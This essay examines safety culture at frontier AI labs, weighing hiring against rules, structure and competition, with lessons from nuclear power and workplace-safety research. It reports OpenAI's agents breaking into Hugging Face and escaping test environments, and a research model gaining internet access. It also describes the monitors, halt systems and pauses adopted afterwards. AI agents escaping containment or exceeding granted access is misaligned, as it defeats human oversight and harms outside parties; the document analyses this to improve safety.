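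Safety training has to reach the people who dislike it, and licences help ensure that it does. Airline pilots who refuse required training cannot legally fly, and American reactor operators also need individual licences. AI researchers need no licence, so one who resents a lab's safety training can take a job at another lab within weeks.

AI technology also changes too fast for much of the detail to last. A reactor operator can train for years on a simulator that copies one control room, and the instructor knows the right response to most emergencies. A lab's procedures may be out of date within a few months. The habits of admitting mistakes and asking for help should last longer, because they don't depend on the model's design. The Kemeny Commission's warning about focusing on the break of a huge pipe should also stay relevant, because a lab that tests mainly for the most dramatic dangers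 could still miss several small failures that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

An AI version of INPO looks possible but difficult. OpenAI has said it will work with other frontier labs on industry-led standards, with or without government support. INPO did more than set standards, because companies also let their peers inspect and grade them. They were willing to do this partly because most had a local monopoly on selling electricity and lost nothing by helping each other. Under a similar system, OpenAI would have to let people from Anthropic or Google watch its researchers at work. Labs might find it easier to accept retired employees or inspectors from other industries, much as INPO recruited from the navy.

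Kroll and colleagues propose that AI companies accept and reward "curmudgeons", people who are critical almost to a fault, and give safety staff senior positions. A culture interview that favours low egos and teamwork might reject some curmudgeons.

### Nuclear-style care, and what the labs have adopted

When David Robinson left OpenAI's safety team in October 2026, he argued that the company "has thrived by trial and error" but could no longer safely work that way. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as wanting layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that no single human mistake can lead to disaster. He wrote, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do."

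Robinson's comparison is a better guide to design than to staffing. Backup systems limit the damage from carelessness without requiring anyone to change how they see themselves. But his remark about other people also suggests hiring some of them. At Three Mile Island, experienced nuclear operators made the accident worse by following a rule they had learned elsewhere, so a lab that hires people from nuclear plants should value their way of asking questions more than their procedures.

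The European Union has gone furthest in asking labs for a safety culture by name. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. One measure in it commits companies to promote a "healthy risk culture" and lists signs of one:

- Leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff.
- Staff can challenge decisions about serious risks.
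- People who assess risks have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate against those who report serious risks to the authorities.

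This measure concerns voice, pay and safety climate. It affects identity only indirectly, through its request that leaders set the tone, and it does not cover hiring or promotion. The nuclear experts of 1991 went further and wanted attitudes to safety to count in both. The survey is a good idea, but a company that reports its own results has a reason to ask easy questions. The Kemeny Commission would also have recognized the danger that companies treat a completed list as proof of safety.

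Coverage is also uneven, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit the code and California's law. The announcement mentions risk assessment, security, incident response and outside experts, but not culture or hiring.

OpenAI's largest changes came after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In August it said it had paused some training for two weeks, its first pause in development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company had judged that Astra, an unreleased model, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its rules required it to pause development at that level. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained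 limited access to the internet.

OpenAI described its new system in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to keep testing the barriers around them. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough.

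These reforms meet much of Robinson's request for layers of backup. They don't change whom OpenAI hires, and they aren't aimed at how its staff see themselves. Shell's programme didn't have that aim either, yet it changed its workers. Safety cases seem most likely to have a similar effect, because an engineer who has to write one must show that a model is safe, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to show that a rocket would fail. If they did this for every model, people who think of themselves as builders might gradually come to think more like the engineers of bridges or reactors. But if managers reward finished safety cases and nobody gains by finding flaws in them, staff might also learn to write persuasive documents.

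The power to halt a job could have a similar influence, depending on who holds it. Shell taught even the newest worker on the platform how to shut it down. If only a few senior people at OpenAI can give the order, other employees may conclude that stopping is somebody else's responsibility. Letting any researcher give it, and thanking the first one who does so over a false alarm, would teach their colleagues better than a training course could that stopping is their responsibility too.

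## How much staff matter compared with rules, structure and competition

If staff become more careful once they have the power to stop a job, that power may matter more than who they are, and a lab could perhaps hire almost anyone. On this view, companies are often careless even when their staff are careful, because rules, structure and competition determine what effect the staff's care has. The evidence comes from accident statistics in older industries, theories of disaster, and what the labs have published and done.

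### Careful people in a careless company

OpenAI's record in 2026 supports this view. David Robinson thought well of his former colleagues on its safety team and blamed the company's reliance on trial and error. In an essay quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable.

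Two OpenAI employees warned executives by email before the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). In its technical report, summarized in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI admits that it missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Having more employees who notice danger would have helped little if executives had ignored them too.

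People who care about a risk can still create it. Kroll and colleagues describe an American system for identifying patients who needed extra medical care. Its developers were worried about racial bias, but they used the cost of patients' past care to measure how ill they were. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same conditions, the system underestimated Black patients' needs.

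A simple example shows how much rules can matter. Suppose five reviewers independently check a model that has a serious flaw. The table gives the chance that they stop its release under three rules.

| Chance that each reviewer objects | One objection is enough | Three must object | All five must object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 6% | Under 0.1% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% | 3% |
| 80% | Over 99.9% | 94% | 33% |

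When a single objection is enough to stop a release, poor reviewers stop the flawed model twice as often as good reviewers who must all object. But the single-objection rule also blocks 41% of safe models if each reviewer objects to 10% of them. Reviewer quality also matters a great deal. When three must object, replacing poor reviewers with good ones raises the chance of stopping the flawed model from 6% to 94%.

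### Traits and climate in accident records

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies of accidents and safe behaviour at work to compare the role of people with that of their surroundings. The last column below, calculated from the paper's correlations with accidents, gives the rough share of people or groups with fewer accidents than average among those who score above average on each measure. The share would be 50% if a measure had no connection with accidents.

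| Measure | Data | Correlation with accidents | Share with fewer accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group's shared view of its safety climate | 421 groups | −0.39 | 63% |
| A worker's conscientiousness | 852 people | −0.26 | 58% |
| A worker's belief that they control events | 2,446 people | −0.26 | 58% |
| A worker's neuroticism | 5,129 people | 0.19 | 44% |
| One worker's own view of the safety climate | 27,639 people | −0.14 | 54% |

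Climate may look more important than character in the first row because that row compares groups, while the rows on character compare individuals. One person's accidents depend heavily on luck, which partly cancels out across a group. Suppose everyone in a group experiences the same climate, and everything else that causes accidents varies independently from person to person. A correlation of 0.14 among individuals would then become 0.39 among groups of nine, although climate would have the same effect on each worker. Among individuals, conscientiousness predicted accidents better than climate did, though the result for conscientiousness comes from only four samples.

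Averaging would also raise the figure for conscientiousness, but only if conscientious people tend to work together. Schneider's attraction-selection-attrition theory predicts that they do, and Christian and colleagues suggest testing whether the theory applies to safety. They suspect that thrill-seekers may choose risky workplaces and then make them riskier.

Climate measures also include some of the effects of hiring. Among groups, personnel practices had the strongest link to accidents of any aspect of climate, at −0.46. This category combines selection, training and rewards, so the figure doesn't show how much selection contributed, and it is based on only 129 groups.

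Christian and colleagues also built a statistical model of how the causes might fit together, in which climate had about three times as much effect on accidents as conscientiousness. But they had too little data on how conscientiousness relates to safety knowledge and motivation, so they took those figures from research on other kinds of job performance. Climate probably matters more than personality, but the difference is less certain than the headline correlations suggest.

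Only 12 of the 90 studies followed workplaces over time. An accident is unlikely to change how conscientious someone is, but it can easily change what they think of their employer, so part of the link between climate and accidents may come from accidents affecting how workers rate the climate. Injury records are also incomplete. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, 2016) cites a US government audit suggesting that workers fail to report up to two-thirds of workplace injuries, partly because they fear punishment or losing a bonus. If people report less where the climate is bad, the records make bad workplaces look safer than they are.

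Most of these studies concern workers who can hurt themselves by skipping a precaution. At an AI lab, a single decision about a release could matter more than thousands of small precautions. The most helpful trait might be a willingness to displease one's boss, which these studies did not measure.

### Accidents that even good staff cannot prevent

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow made the best-known argument that structure matters more than staff. He classified systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely spreads. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that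 such systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them.

One reason is that a system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts and 161,700 groups of three, so its operators cannot test every combination. Perrow also thought that such systems make contradictory demands on their staff, because complexity requires people on the spot to use their judgment, while tight coupling requires them to follow central orders without delay. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

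The US Navy's record of running reactors without a reactor accident counts against a strong version of this claim, as does the sharp fall in emergency shutdowns at American power plants after Three Mile Island. Perrow could reply that an inevitable accident may still take a long time to happen, but delaying it is valuable. If better staff cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%, the chance of having one within 50 years falls from 64% to 39%.

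AI labs are complex, but they may be less tightly coupled than a reactor. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face break-in with its new monitors, the monitors gave 30 hours' warning, which suggests that staff would have had time to intervene. That time will probably shrink as agents work faster and in larger numbers.

Kroll and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from similar ideas. They argue that safety is a property of a whole system, including its managers and their incentives, and that accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. The model is only one part, so training it to refuse dangerous requests cannot alone make the system safe. They would rather design hazards out of a system than rely on people to control them.

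OpenAI did something like this when it stopped giving its frontier models live internet access during training. This restriction works whether or not the engineer on duty is careful. But somebody at OpenAI has to keep it in place, and they may feel strong pressure to restore access if a rival's models seem to learn faster with it.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett and colleagues focus more on the organization around the system. Like Vaughan, they think the drift towards accepting danger "does not require villains". They therefore want safety staff to have the authority to delay or stop a release without being overruled by the managers responsible for shipping it. They also want companies to record safety objections and answer them in writing. Under that policy, the two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives would at least have been entitled to a reasoned reply.

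This is a good proposal, but it still needs the right people. Before the *Challenger* launch, Thiokol's head of engineering gave way when he could have held to his advice against flying. A safety chief whom nobody can overrule may still hesitate to stop a launch that a thousand colleagues have worked on. Barkett and colleagues also accept that AI labs know far more about their dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. They argue that this awareness will not prevent the drift unless the structure changes, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

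### Pressure to ship

Competition could make both good staff and good rules ineffective. Even if the executives who received the two OpenAI employees' warnings had been more cautious, they would have faced the same rivals and might have lost customers, investors or their jobs by waiting.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety rules both allowed the company to judge its safeguards partly against what rivals do. Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the company might lower its requirements if another developer's models reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, on the reasoning that its own model would then add little to the danger. But if several labs reason this way, the least careful one can set the standard for all of them.

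Even so, labs have slowed down without waiting for their rivals. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, and Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* that Anthropic also temporarily paused some training. These pauses show that competition leaves labs some choice, but the pauses were short.

How long a lab can afford to pause depends partly on its lead. A lab eight weeks ahead of its nearest rival can pause for two weeks and still be six weeks ahead, but four such pauses would erase the lead if the rival kept going. Cautious staff can therefore achieve most at a lab with a comfortable lead, or at one whose leaders are willing to fall behind. Nobody has yet tested whether a frontier lab could survive pausing for a year while its rivals continued.

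In eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, Nick Moës, who heads the policy group The Future Society, warns that OpenAI could be "replaced by Anthropic" if it keeps slowing down while others do not. He thinks a pause has to cover the whole industry.

Many lab employees seem to agree. According to eWeek, more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a letter urging governments and companies to jointly set the pace of frontier development. They are a small minority, since Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees. But they have a reasonable answer to the claim that staff cannot resist competition, because they are asking for a rule that would also bind their employers' rivals. If such a rule comes about, worried employees will deserve some of the credit.

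### What outside raters can see

Outsiders who want to compare the labs' cultures usually have to rely on published documents. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and the median was 18%. DeepSeek had not published a framework.

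One criterion was risk culture, meaning whether the framework makes awareness of risk part of daily work. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower, and the higher scores rest on little evidence about culture. The chip maker NVIDIA scored highest, with 75%, for measures such as regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of danger. Anthropic and xAI each scored 50%, Anthropic for compulsory training in information security and xAI for saying that it might survey its employees about future developments in AI.

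Another criterion was how well the company protects people who speak up. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, both scored 90%. Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of its policy, protection from retaliation, and no agreements that would stop former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it publishes. For example, xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits. The paper's method checks whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process works. It also leaves out other documents, so OpenAI would get no credit for its separate policy on raising concerns.

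OpenAI's scores show that ratings based on documents can mislead. The company received 90% for its internal Safety Advisory Group and 90% for a board committee with the power to review safety decisions, yet neither body seems to have prevented the failures that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Warnings may never have reached them, but a rating based on documents couldn't detect that either.

Raters also disagree. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of evidence, gave Meta 5% and DeepMind 20%. Ratings like these help hold companies to their promises, but they provide very little evidence of how a lab's staff would respond to a warning.

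### Where people still decide

The best reply to the structural arguments is that people write the rules, decide whether to follow them and choose when to stop. OpenAI's rules could require its first pause only after somebody judged Astra's cybersecurity risk to be "Critical", knowing how much work that would interrupt. Anthropic's leaders rewrote a rule that could have required a pause.

The frameworks leave a lot to such judgments. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Under xAI's framework, for instance, the company "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if its risks are "material and unjustifiable". The vaguer a rule is, the more its effect depends on who applies it, and two executives with the same test results could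 read this one and reach opposite decisions.

This reply applies mainly to a few powerful people. A board's choice of chief executive probably affects a lab's safety more than its next hundred engineering hires, as Boeing's experience after its merger suggests. Ordinary staff have influence because leaders need their information and their work. They can discover a danger and refuse to hide it, or threaten to leave together, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023. A lab that hired only people who don't notice dangers or don't mind them would lose that check, and a stricter written policy would not fully replace it.

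### A study that could settle more of it

No study has yet compared the effects of staff, rules and competition across AI labs. Six labs are too few to compare as whole companies, because a correlation between staff attitudes and safety would have to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant, about twice the correlation found for group climate in older industries. If a study compared 100 teams within those labs instead, a correlation of 0.20 would be enough.

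Researchers would first need the lab's hiring records, including the interview scores of rejected applicants. They would also need to survey recruits before they started work and every few months afterwards. Together, the records and surveys would show whether the lab had selected cautious people or made them cautious. If equally qualified recruits could work in several teams, the lab could assign them at random, so that a team's existing culture would not determine who joined it.

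The outcome is harder to measure, because counting reported incidents could be misleading, as Edmondson's study of hospital units suggests. A better method would be to plant harmless faults, such as an altered test result or a monitor that has quietly stopped working, and record who reports them and how quickly managers act. Burbano and Chiles used a similar method in their phone-call experiment. To have a good chance of detecting an increase in reporting from 50% to 65%, researchers would need about 170 planted faults in each group, and more if the same teams received several.

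A lab could compare the effects of staff and rules by giving some teams the power to stop a release several months before giving it to others. If planted faults led to delays only in teams with that power, regardless of who worked there, the structural view would look right. If cautious teams did better both with and without that power, hiring would matter too. Researchers could also record when rivals released new models and check whether teams became less careful in the following weeks.

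Barkett and colleagues propose an easier test that needs no access to the labs. Researchers would code each revision of a lab's safety policy as stricter or looser and place it on a timeline. The changes should follow new evidence about safety if the lab is learning, and competitors' releases if it is drifting. This test would be worth running now, but because leaders write these policies, it would reveal little about the rest of the staff.

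The larger study would need the labs' cooperation, and the least careful labs have the most reason to refuse. Many banks refused when researchers wanted to test their employees' honesty. Regulators could start with surveys. The European code of practice already treats anonymous staff surveys as one sign of a healthy risk culture, so the EU could ask the companies that signed it to use the same questions every year and let an outside body publish the answers.
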